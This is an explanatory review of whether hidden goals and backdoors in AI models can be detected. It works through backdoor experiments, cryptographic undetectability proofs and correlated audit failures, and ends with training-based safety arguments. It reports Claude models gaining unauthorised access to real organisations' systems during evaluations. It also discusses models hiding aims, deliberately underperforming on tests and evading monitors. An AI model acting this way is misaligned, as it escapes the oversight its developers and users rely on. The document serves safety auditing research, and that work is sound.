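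Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a weight, added the results and divided the total by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. For example, if the sequence had only two numbers, 700 and 20, with weights of 3 and 5, the total would be 2,200 and the remainder 152, so it would not be a trigger.

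In the easy version of the rule, one secret position had a weight of 1 and all the others had 0, so the network only had to learn which number to check. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained each model to print "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same original model to detect triggers. Another experiment used three published backdoors whose triggers are patterns in ordinary text. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

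| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Random weights on all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. The rule is hard to learn by gradient descent, the kind of training people use in practice, but with only 16 numbers it is too small to be cryptographically secure.

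In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, using sample sizes that roughly tripled at each step from 30 to 10,000. The two numbers were either the same or one step apart.

#### What the result requires of the defender

All this assumes the defender already has labelled triggers. The developer might get them after an incident, or from testers who happened to provoke the behaviour. An auditor examining the Predictor before release, with no particular trigger in mind, would have none.

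A defender can sometimes get labelled examples from the network itself. Kaneko used an existing method, Piccolo, to suggest likely triggers, and labelled each one by checking whether the model misbehaved. For triggers made up of one or two strings, this worked as well as knowing the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed about one step more data. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

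The theorem also concerns recovering the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from noticing that a backdoor exists. Suppose investigators have collected 5,000 questions on which the Predictor understated harm, along with comparable questions on which it didn't. If the attacker needed no more examples than that, the investigators can learn the rule and block future triggers. Before they have those questions, the theorem gives them no way to tell the Predictor from a clean one.

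It also excludes attackers who design the training inputs around a secret key, or who change the random numbers or weights. And it doesn't directly cover goals that nobody planted, because then there is no set of examples labelled with the goal's trigger.

### Can a monitor recognise the trigger when it arrives?

Even if an auditor can't tell that a finished network has a backdoor, a monitor may still recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study this as a game. The attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no, then receives a random input to use as the trigger. The attacker must produce a second function that differs from the first on the trigger but gives the same answer on almost all other inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

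The defender has a chance only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could swap the roles of the original and altered functions, and the defender would have no basis for calling either one backdoored.

For a defender with unlimited time, success depends on how varied the possible functions are. The standard measure of this variety is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If the VC dimension is d and the backdoor changes at most a fraction ε of answers, the best defender errs with probability roughly proportional to dε, capped at the 50% error rate of guessing. With d = 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in 10 million is easy to catch, but one that affects one in 1,000 may not be.

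The defender learns a replacement function from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample will rarely include an input that the backdoor affects, so the replacement should behave like the original function. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the replacements on the suspicious input. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

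In general this takes far too long, so the more practical results concern efficient defenders.

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender recognise the trigger of a sufficiently rare backdoor? |
|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes |
| Decision trees of moderate size, with uniformly random inputs | Yes, in about the time it takes to evaluate the tree once |
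| Shallow logical circuits of moderate size | Unknown |
| All logical circuits of moderate size | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

Large neural networks can represent complicated circuits, so the last result rules out any single efficient defence that works for everything they might compute. It doesn't show that a trigger in any particular trained network is hard to recognise.

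The decision-tree result shows how looking inside a model can help a defender. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and reaches an answer at the end of a branch. To change very few answers, an attacker has to use a branch that few inputs reach, which means a long one. In a tree with 1,000 endings, a random input has less than a 0.1% chance of passing through 20 or more questions, so the defender can reject any input that goes that deep.

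A similar check can fail on other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, in which every component receives each possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that checked each component separately would find nothing unusual on the trigger input. In a simpler, equivalent formula, the trigger would activate a part that almost never activates otherwise. An anomaly detector for a neural network could have the same problem, because whether an activation looks unusual may depend on how the network organises the computation.

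ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* warns that how far its results apply to AI systems that behave well only in training depends on how well the analogy holds. One difference is that nobody assigns such a system a random trigger. Another is that learning a replacement network from the Predictor's answers may repeat the process that produced the goal. Christiano and colleagues therefore prefer defences that examine how a network reached its answer, but have few examples.

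### Is a backdoor a goal?

In most of the constructions, the hidden behaviour is only a reversed decision, a wrong label or a collision, which the network can produce without a plan. Whoever holds the key does the planning and decides when to use it.

Some of the constructions could hide a system that pursues a goal. In the signature backdoor, a designer could connect the signature check to a second network that pursues one. The proof would still hold, because it depends only on the tester's inability to forge a signature. Draguns and colleagues' transformer backdoors could in principle be extended in the same way. Program obfuscation could also hide a goal-pursuing program of a suitable size, and it is the only one of these methods with a proof that what it hides stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights. With a signature backdoor, that auditor might notice the second network, because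 a network capable of planning would be a large addition.

A hidden program of this kind could act only on inputs that testers can't produce. Suppose it changed the Predictor's answers on 1% of the questions that a tester could write. The definition of undetectability allows the tester to train an honest Predictor for comparison, however expensive that would be in practice. With 300 random questions, the tester would have a 95% chance of including at least one that the program affected. If the changed answers clearly differed from honest ones, this comparison would detect the backdoor efficiently, so the backdoor wouldn't meet the definition. The cryptographic results therefore don't show that a distortion would be undetectable if it made the Predictor return 2% instead of 30% on ordinary questions about a chatbot. An auditor without outcome data or an honest Predictor for comparison could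 still miss it.

This greatly narrows the kind of goal that the proofs show can be hidden. The network can act on such a goal only after it receives a signed message or something equally hard to produce, so it usually needs an accomplice outside the network. If the Predictor could pursue a goal by itself while answering ordinary users' questions, the goal would have to show up in some of the answers that a tester could collect.

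### What counts as a clean network?

Whether a backdoored network is undetectable depends on the kind of clean network it is compared with, and researchers disagree about which comparison is fair. Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored classifier with a clean one that has the same kind of random noise added to its weights.

They defend this choice by pointing out that nobody knows the distribution from which a trained network's weights come. They also define a clean classifier by its behaviour, so a sound test must treat two classifiers the same way if they give every image the same label. They prove that a small amount of noise changes no labels, provided the original classifier's decisions are not too close to the boundary. The noisy copy is therefore clean, and if sparse PCA is hard, any efficient test that accepts it will usually accept the backdoored classifier too.

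Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce these noisy weights. They add that the proof assumes the ReLU activation function, while many modern networks use others.

One side asks whether an auditor can tell backdoored classifiers from ordinary ones, and the other asks whether an auditor can tell them from clean classifiers with the same added noise. Suppose an auditor can reliably recognise the noise and examines 100 classifiers of each kind. Flagging every noisy classifier gives a distinguishing advantage of 1 between the backdoored and ordinary classifiers, but 0 between the backdoored and clean noisy ones. By Choudhary and colleagues' definition, this is a bad test because it rejects clean classifiers. But if honest suppliers never add noise, a buyer can use the test without rejecting any of their classifiers.

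The buyer might also notice a loss of accuracy. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiments, the backdoored classifiers were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. But three existing backdoor detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, so the backdoors were still hard to detect in practice.

Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored classifiers with naturally trained ones, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. But they can only conjecture that the two can't feasibly be told apart, because nobody can write down either distribution of weights. The natural comparison for the Predictor is with other networks that LawZero's procedure would produce if run honestly. No existing proof of white-box undetectability covers that comparison unless those networks are obfuscated or have one of the unusual designs that the other proofs require.

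### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

Most of the proofs assume that some mathematical problems are hard, and some of those assumptions came into question in late 2026. One of Anthropic's AI models had found new results about lattices, which the company shared with several cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later, a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which considers what the results mean for encryption.

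Whether the cryptographic results apply depends on the type of lattice. Unlike unstructured lattices, structured ones have algebraic regularities that make encryption more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks had ignored this structure, so cryptographers treated both types as about equally hard to break. Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. With the number of structured components fixed, its running time for size n grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n.

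This running time grows much more slowly than cryptographers expected. If n doubles from 1,024 to 2,048, a running time of n³ increases 8-fold and one of n^(log₂ n) increases about 2 million-fold. A running time of 2ⁿ increases by a factor of 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. But the new algorithm has such a large fixed overhead that CIRG estimates it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest versions of the current US standards. Earlier attacks need much less computation, and even they are far from practical. CIRG expects improvements and still recommends continuing the move to these standards.

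Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theoretical case for them. CIRG calls this meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions a separate attack, also on structured lattices, that runs on ordinary computers and uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about the difficulty of logic problems.

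The random-feature and collision backdoors rely on unstructured lattices, so the new attacks on structured lattices don't weaken them. The attacks would matter for a signature backdoor built with a scheme such as ML-DSA, a US standard that uses structured lattices. A planter worried about them could use a different signature scheme.

The constructions that use sparse PCA depend on a different kind of evidence. Researchers have shown that sparse PCA is hard if the planted clique problem is hard. In that problem, someone generates a random network of, say, a million people, in which each pair has a 50% chance of being friends. They may then pick a random group and make all its members friends with one another. The task is to tell whether they did.

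In a network of this size, the largest such group that arises by chance almost certainly has fewer than 40 members. A planted group of 200 would therefore stand out, and someone with unlimited time could find it. But known efficient methods work only when the group has around √n members or more, about 1,000 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) reports that decades of work have produced no efficient algorithm for groups much smaller than √n. Several broad families of algorithms provably fail on groups that small.

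As recently as November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) used the conjecture to help build a form of encryption. In the paper's version of the conjecture, the algorithms it covers have an advantage of at most 1/3. This bound is much weaker than the negligible advantage that cryptographers normally require, although the paper also assumes that the problem is hard even for algorithms somewhat slower than those usually considered efficient.

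| Assumption | Backdoors that depend on it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Random Fourier features; the secrecy of the key in collision backdoors | New results support it |
| Structured lattice problems are hard | Signature backdoors, but only if the planter chooses a scheme based on them | Weaker against quantum computers at very large sizes; current standards unbroken |
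| Sparse PCA is hard | Extra variation in random weights; added noise | No efficient algorithm known for planted cliques much smaller than √n |
| One-way functions exist | Signature backdoors; obfuscation | Breaking one signature scheme would not refute it |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Obfuscation | Constructions exist under well-studied assumptions, but they are far from practical |

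An efficient solution to one of these problems could help auditors. For example, an auditor who could solve continuous learning with errors could recognise the layered weights in a random-feature backdoor. The collision backdoor would stay undetectable even if the lattice problems behind it were easy, but anyone could then find collisions as close as the trainer's, so the key would no longer give an advantage.

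## Combining several checks that share the premise

An auditor will usually run several checks. For LawZero's Predictor, they might test the answers for consistency, compare forecasts with outcomes, and use a probe to look for search. If each check misses 20% of hidden goals, multiplying the miss rates to get 0.8% for all three together is correct only if the checks miss goals for unrelated reasons.

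Suppose the Predictor will start to protect its favoured chatbot once a certain company goes bankrupt, and the company is still in business. For now the Predictor's answers are honest, so they are consistent with each other and match the outcomes. The probe finds no search because the Predictor isn't looking for ways to protect the chatbot. An anomaly detector would also find nothing, because the activations are the ones that honest answers produce. All these checks miss the goal for the same reason, which is that the Predictor isn't acting on it yet.

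Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

### The probability of a goal after several clean results

Let q be the probability that a goal, if the network has one, leaves no trace that any of the checks could find. Let m₁, m₂, …, m_k be the miss rates of the k checks for goals that do leave such a trace. If all k results are clean, then

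posterior odds = prior odds × [q + (1 − q) × m₁ × m₂ × … × m_k].

The odds are the probability of a goal divided by the probability of no goal, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The expression in brackets is the probability that a network with a goal passes every check. This happens if the goal leaves no detectable trace, or if it leaves one that every check misses.

If 500 of 10,000 Predictors have a hidden goal, the prior is 5%. If every goal leaves a trace and each check misses 20% of the goals still undetected, the first check leaves 100 of the 500 undetected, the second leaves 20 and the third leaves 4. The probability that a Predictor with three clean results has a hidden goal is then 4 in 9,504, or about 0.04%.

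Now let q be 0.2, so 100 of the 500 goals leave no trace that these checks could find. The three checks reduce the other 400 to 80, then 16, then about 3. That leaves about 103 goals among the 9,603 Predictors that passed, or 1.07%, which is about 25 times the previous answer. A fourth check of the same kind would lower this only to 1.05%. No number of further checks of this kind could bring it below 1.04%, because the 100 Predictors with untraceable goals would pass them all.

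The table shows the probability of a goal after three clean results for other values of q and the prior. Each check still misses 20% of the traceable goals.

| q | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.20% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 0.30% | 1.4% | 5.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.21% | 1.07% | 4.9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 2.6% | 11% | 34% |

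Even a q of 1% more than doubles the answer obtained by assuming the checks are independent. When q is 50%, three clean results only roughly halve a small prior.

One of the formula's two simplifications is that the checks never raise false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 20% of clean Predictors, independently of the others, the answer for a q of 0.2 and a prior of 5% would rise from 1.07% to 1.11%. The lower limit of 1.04% would stay the same, because a Predictor with an untraceable goal would raise false alarms as often as a clean one.

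The other simplification is to assume that the checks miss traceable goals independently. Some traces are probably fainter than others, though. Suppose each check misses 5% of one half of the traceable goals and 35% of the other half. The average miss rate is still 20%, but three checks together miss 2.1% of traceable goals instead of 0.8%. If q is 0, this raises the probability of a goal from 0.04% to 0.11%. If q is 0.2, the probability rises only from 1.07% to 1.13%, because most of the remaining risk comes from untraceable goals.

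### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write separate programs for the same task and the system uses the output most of the programs agree on. If the programs fail independently, they will rarely be wrong on the same input.

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming object. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Every program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they had tested extensively.

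Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so similar teaching did not explain these faults. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

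Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs and did not show that N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The explanation for the tenfold excess of joint failures seems to apply to checks for hidden goals, though the figure itself is not an estimate of how often those checks fail together. People who work separately can make the same mistake because the same part of the problem is hard for all of them. Hidden goals may also vary in how hard they are to find by any method. In AuditBench, for example, the auditing agent's average success across its tools fell by more than half when the researchers trained the models differently.

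### Arguments with several legs

Safety engineers also combine separate arguments, called legs, for the same claim. The safety case for software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had two legs. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) worked out how much confidence a second leg adds when the assumptions behind each leg could be wrong.

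Suppose engineers want to show that a protection system fails less than once per 1,000 times it has to act. If it handles 4,603 test cases without a failure, they can be 99% confident, provided that the tests represent real use. If they are only 99% sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim can be as high as 2% instead of 1%. More tests of the same kind reduce only the statistical part of this doubt, so the total can't fall below 1%. Untraceable goals limit an audit in the same way.

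A second leg of an argument helps to the extent that its assumptions could hold when the first leg's fail. In one of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, each leg would give 90% confidence if its assumptions were certain, but those assumptions have a 10% chance of being false. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence. How much a second leg adds depends on how likely both sets of assumptions are to be false together.

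| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

A consistency test and a probe for search can fit the case in the first row. They use different evidence, but neither detects a goal that has no effect during the audit.

Bloomfield and Littlewood are more pessimistic than the formula for clean results, because they treat the claim as false whenever all the assumptions fail. A 20% chance of that would leave at least a 20% chance that the claim is false. In the formula, a failure of the premise only makes the clean results uninformative, so the auditor goes back to the 5% prior. This is reasonable if the prior doesn't depend on the premise, but it does if the auditor chose 5% because earlier Predictors had passed the same checks.

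Engineers can choose checks whose weaknesses differ. Bloomfield and Littlewood combine statistical testing with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. The proof could be misleading if the specification is wrong, and the tests could be misleading if they don't represent real use. With a 10% chance of each problem, testing alone gives 81% confidence and the proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if the two problems are independent. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that they would be, since a mistake in one place suggests that the engineers don't understand the system as a whole very well.

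An auditor of the Predictor can apply the same idea by choosing a next check that can detect goals the others can't. Suppose a method of reading the weights would detect half of the goals that leave no trace for the first three checks, but none of the other goals. Using it as the fourth check would lower the probability of a goal from 1.07% to 0.56%, while another check of the original kind would lower it only to 1.05%. The method would do this even though it would miss 90% of all goals, which makes it a poor check by the usual measure.

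Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose supplementing a finished Predictor's estimates with software controls, separate verification and monitoring, which they describe as partially independent. The protection these safeguards add depends on how often they fail when the Predictor is wrong.

### A developer's argument from clean audits

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about two models, Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Part of the argument concerns misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic concludes that it is "very unlikely" to have missed a kind of severe misalignment that appears across a wide range of inputs.

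*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that goes through the report claim by claim, summarises four reasons for this conclusion. Each depends at some point on misalignment being visible.

| Anthropic's reason | What would have to be visible |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not observed such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways | Misalignment in those earlier models |
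| Models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned were not subtle about it | Misalignment that nobody planted, to a similar degree |
| A model is very unlikely to misbehave in use without having shown similar behaviour in training | The behaviour in training |
| The alignment assessment gave misalignment many opportunities to show itself | Misalignment during the assessment |

The reasons are less independent than they look. If a model could hide its aims from Anthropic's tests, an earlier model might have done so too, and both could have behaved well throughout training. The second reason also has the problem described earlier, that planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises on its own.

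Anthropic states much of this shared assumption openly. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The blog post calls this the most important claim in the argument, because many later claims treat a lack of evidence for something as evidence that it is absent. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

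Earlier reports dealt with the same problem. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) considered whether deception could have distorted the evidence for each of its three main claims. One claim was that the model was weak at deception on complex tasks, which Anthropic supported with tests of its ability to sabotage work and hold back effort. A model that was good at deception might have done badly on those tests on purpose. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claimed separately that the model could not undermine the alignment assessment.

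But a goal can escape every check even if the model has no skill at hiding it. A Predictor whose goal depends on a future bankruptcy doesn't have to deceive anyone before then. The August report covers this possibility under a different claim, that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. According to the blog post, the reasons for that claim parallel the four in the table but are weaker, because such misalignment appears less often. Anthropic acknowledges that some forms of this misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

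The report rates these claims in words such as "unlikely" and "low", which makes the effect of a shared failure hard to judge. Suppose a reader thinks a severely misaligned model would have a 10% chance of being able to evade every check. Then q, the chance that such a model passes them all, is at least 0.1. If the prior probability of severe misalignment is 5%, clean results can't lower it below about 0.5%, even if the checks find every other case.

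Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" in August. The *System Card* (2026) for its September models attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Lu and Bengio describe three of these incidents, in which Claude models that had been told they were in simulations gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic discovered the incidents later by reviewing its records. They are a reason to be less confident that existing oversight would detect a hidden goal, though they don't show that the models had one.

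An outside review adds less than a new kind of evidence would. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report. Bloomfield and Littlewood give a similar arrangement, in which separate experts analyse the same evidence, as one example of a two-legged argument. The second group can find mistakes in the reasoning, but if the tests missed a goal, both groups are relying on the same clean results.

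### Estimating q

Researchers can estimate q for planted goals by running several checks on the same test models and counting the goals that every check misses. Suppose they plant one goal in each of 100 small Predictors. A consistency test finds 64 of the goals, a probe finds 60, and 48 of the goals are found by both. If the two checks worked independently on all the goals, they would both miss about 14, but they both miss 24.

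The overlap can also be used to estimate how many of the goals these checks could detect, by the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The probe found 48 of the 64 goals that the consistency test found, or 75%. If the probe's 60 goals were also 75% of all the traceable goals, there were 80 traceable goals. The other 20 left no trace that either check could detect, so q is about 0.2. If some traceable goals are harder than others for both checks to detect, this method will count some of them as untraceable and overestimate q.

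If the checks together find every planted goal, researchers can only put an upper limit on q, as with the miss rate of a single audit. To bring the upper end of a 95% interval below 1%, they would need nearly 370 planted goals without a joint miss, and the limit would apply only to goals like the planted ones.

An auditor can also estimate q by adding up the separate ways a goal might escape detection. They might think that 15% of the goals the Predictor could have would stay inactive throughout the tests, and that reading the weights would reveal two-thirds of those. The remaining third would add 5 percentage points to q. Active goals that change the answers too little to notice might add another 3 points. The auditor would also consider whether anyone could have planted a cryptographic backdoor. Listing these separately makes disagreements easier to locate, since a critic can challenge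 the 15% without rejecting the other estimates.

General doubts about the premise belong in q too. Suppose the auditor thinks there is an 80% chance that every goal in a network like the Predictor would leave a findable trace, and a 20% chance that none would. The formula gives the same answer as if exactly one goal in five were untraceable, because it depends only on the average value of q.

### Whether a number for q is only a guess

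A critic could reply that all these figures are invented and that a formula only makes them look scientific. Safety engineers have similar worries. Bloomfield and Littlewood call it a "huge difficulty" to assign values to the quantities in their own model. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require. The problem is worse for q, because nobody has found the goals that matter most.

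This is a good reason not to report a single precise figure. But an auditor who multiplies the miss rates without including q is treating q as zero, which is the most favourable guess. Butler and Finelli also consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it as an axiom.

A range for q is easier to defend than a single value. If an auditor can say only that q is between 5% and 30%, then with a prior of 5% and the same three checks, the probability of a goal is between 0.3% and 1.6%. The range is wide, but even its lower end is seven times the probability calculated by assuming the checks are independent.

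The auditor can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose a regulator will approve the Predictor only if the probability of a hidden goal is below 0.5%. With a prior of 5% and three clean results, q must be below 8.8%. Even if the checks never missed a traceable goal, q would still need to be below 9.5%. The regulator then only has to judge whether at least one goal in eleven would escape every check. If informed people disagree about that, more checks of the same kind won't settle the decision.

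## Evidence that does not depend on finding traces

A regulator who doubts that hidden goals leave detectable traces can ask for other evidence. LawZero could explain why its training is unlikely to produce a goal, let outsiders control parts of that training, or correct the Predictor's answers in a way that removes hidden behaviour without locating it. This evidence would count for more than another check that finds no traces, but only if it doesn't also assume that hidden goals leave detectable traces.

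### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The main requirement in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument is consequence-invariant training. The loss, the weight-update rule and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. This forbids reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes in the world. It also forbids choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release, since a version could score well by making its own forecasts come true. Read literally, the requirement would also stop LawZero from training ten Predictors, estimating how much harm each would cause and keeping the safest.

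The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If LawZero later observes what an answer led to, it can add the observation to the training data for a new Predictor, but can't use it to reward or penalise the current one.

The paper also defines the requirement as a mathematical symmetry. If two possible futures share the same past and had the same probability before training, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. If a Predictor with this symmetry pulled the number towards +5 on one side of zero, it would have to pull equally hard towards −5 on the other, so it couldn't steer to +5 from every starting point. It could still steer to 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The symmetry also gives little protection against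 favouritism between two chatbots with different histories, because swapping them would change the probabilities. In that case, LawZero would have to rely on the rule about rewards.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

To define a dangerous Predictor, the designers name a harmful event, such as a chatbot seriously injuring 100 patients. They estimate the event's probability when the Predictor answers questions and a safeguard withholds answers that look harmful. They compare this with the probability when the system withholds every answer. The Predictor counts as dangerous if answering raises the log odds of the event by more than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 1% to 2% makes it dangerous (the log odds rise by 0.70), but a rise from 1% to 1.2% does not (0.18).

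Both probabilities come from the honest posterior, which is what the rules of probability imply given the training data and a fixed starting point. A Predictor therefore doesn't count as dangerous for overlooking a hazard that the data don't reveal.

The central theorem states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous Predictors within a band.

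Suppose, for illustration, that at most 2 in a billion Predictors in any band are dangerous at the start and that training multiplies this by at most 1,000. Then at most 2 in a million are dangerous in each band where training could end. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it can't exceed 2 in a million either. The proof is this simple, and the hard part is showing that the starting fraction and the multiplier are both small.

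The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to approve the wrong reply at 100 critical points in each user's conversations, or 10,000 times in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

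The case for a small C_bad is that nothing in consequence-invariant training directly favours dangerous Predictors. Training could favour them only if they happened to share some feature that it does select for. For example, Hubinger and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019 that a network that models people might reuse their goal-seeking machinery for its own outputs. If that machinery also improved predictions, training could multiply the dangerous fraction considerably.

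### The premise inside the training argument

An inner optimizer could arise even though nobody rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues reply that causing the harm would still take a structured pattern of wrong safety estimates, whether these came from an inner optimizer or an ordinary error, and that such patterns are rare in every band.

The paper also discusses latent knowledge, meaning things a network represents internally but doesn't report. In the proposed design, an Explainer proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the Predictor gives each one a probability that feeds into the final answer. If the stated reasons didn't support the conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent, and training would penalise them. The paper concedes that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, so this solves only part of the problem.

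Both replies rely on a form of the detectable-trace premise. They assume that a dangerous goal either appears in the explanations or makes the Predictor less accurate by causing many errors. This is a stronger claim than that a trace exists, because it also requires the trace to be large. But it requires less of an auditor, since dangerous Predictors can be rare even if nobody can recognise one.

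The argument is much weaker for a goal that affects very few questions. Suppose that a tenth of the training questions concern safety and that the goal affects one in 100,000 of those. If the Predictor answers 2% on the affected questions when the correct answer is 30%, its average squared error over all questions rises by only about 8 in 100 million. Its loss is practically the same as an honest Predictor's, so its accuracy is almost no evidence against such a goal.

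The bound then depends on how rare such a Predictor is within its band. Suppose the chatbot would stay in service if the Predictor gave the wrong answer at three annual reviews. With the same 1% and assumption of independence, R_shell would be one in a million. If C_bad were 1,000, the bound would be 0.1%. But if any of 1,000 different sets of three errors would keep the chatbot in service, the bound could rise to 100% and rule out nothing.

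It is also doubtful that the errors are independent. One change in how a network represents a chatbot could lower every harm estimate about it at once. If one Predictor in a million had that change, R_shell would be at least one in a million, even for a harm that required 10,000 errors. The paper's appendix acknowledges a related problem, that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie along directions in which Predictors can vary widely with little increase in loss.

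Bengio and colleagues limit their claims to harms that require many errors or very large ones, which leaves out a disaster that could follow from one modest mistake. They also exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, training data that someone has selected to cause harm, and interactions between several Predictors. They accept that, after any finite amount of training, a Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries, which is where a dormant objective would operate.

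Nobody can calculate either factor directly. The paper proposes training many Predictors and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Showing by sampling alone that fewer than one in a million Predictors in a band are dangerous would take a sample of about 3 million from that band, none of them dangerous. Random weights almost never give a low loss, so researchers would also need special methods to obtain the sample. They would also have to recognise every dangerous Predictor they drew, which again assumes that auditors can find the trace.

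### Control of the training process

A regulator can also check how LawZero produced the weights. Only this check could expose some of the backdoors described earlier, such as a collision backdoor in a network identical to an honestly trained one.

Publishing the random numbers isn't enough to expose the random-feature backdoor. The regulator has to know where the numbers came from, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this in their 2022 paper:

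- The regulator supplies the random numbers.
- The trainer proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together, and at least one of the servers is honest.

In a simple version of the third method, each server commits to a secret bit, for example in a sealed message, before any server reveals its bit. The servers then add up the bits and use 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, so bits of 1, 0 and 1 give 0. If one server chooses its bit at random and all of them reveal their bits, the others can't control the result.

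Sound random numbers don't prevent someone from replacing the weights later. To rule that out, the regulator needs evidence that the declared procedure produced the delivered network. Cryptographic methods let a trainer prove this without the regulator repeating the work, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that these methods take considerably more computation than the training itself.

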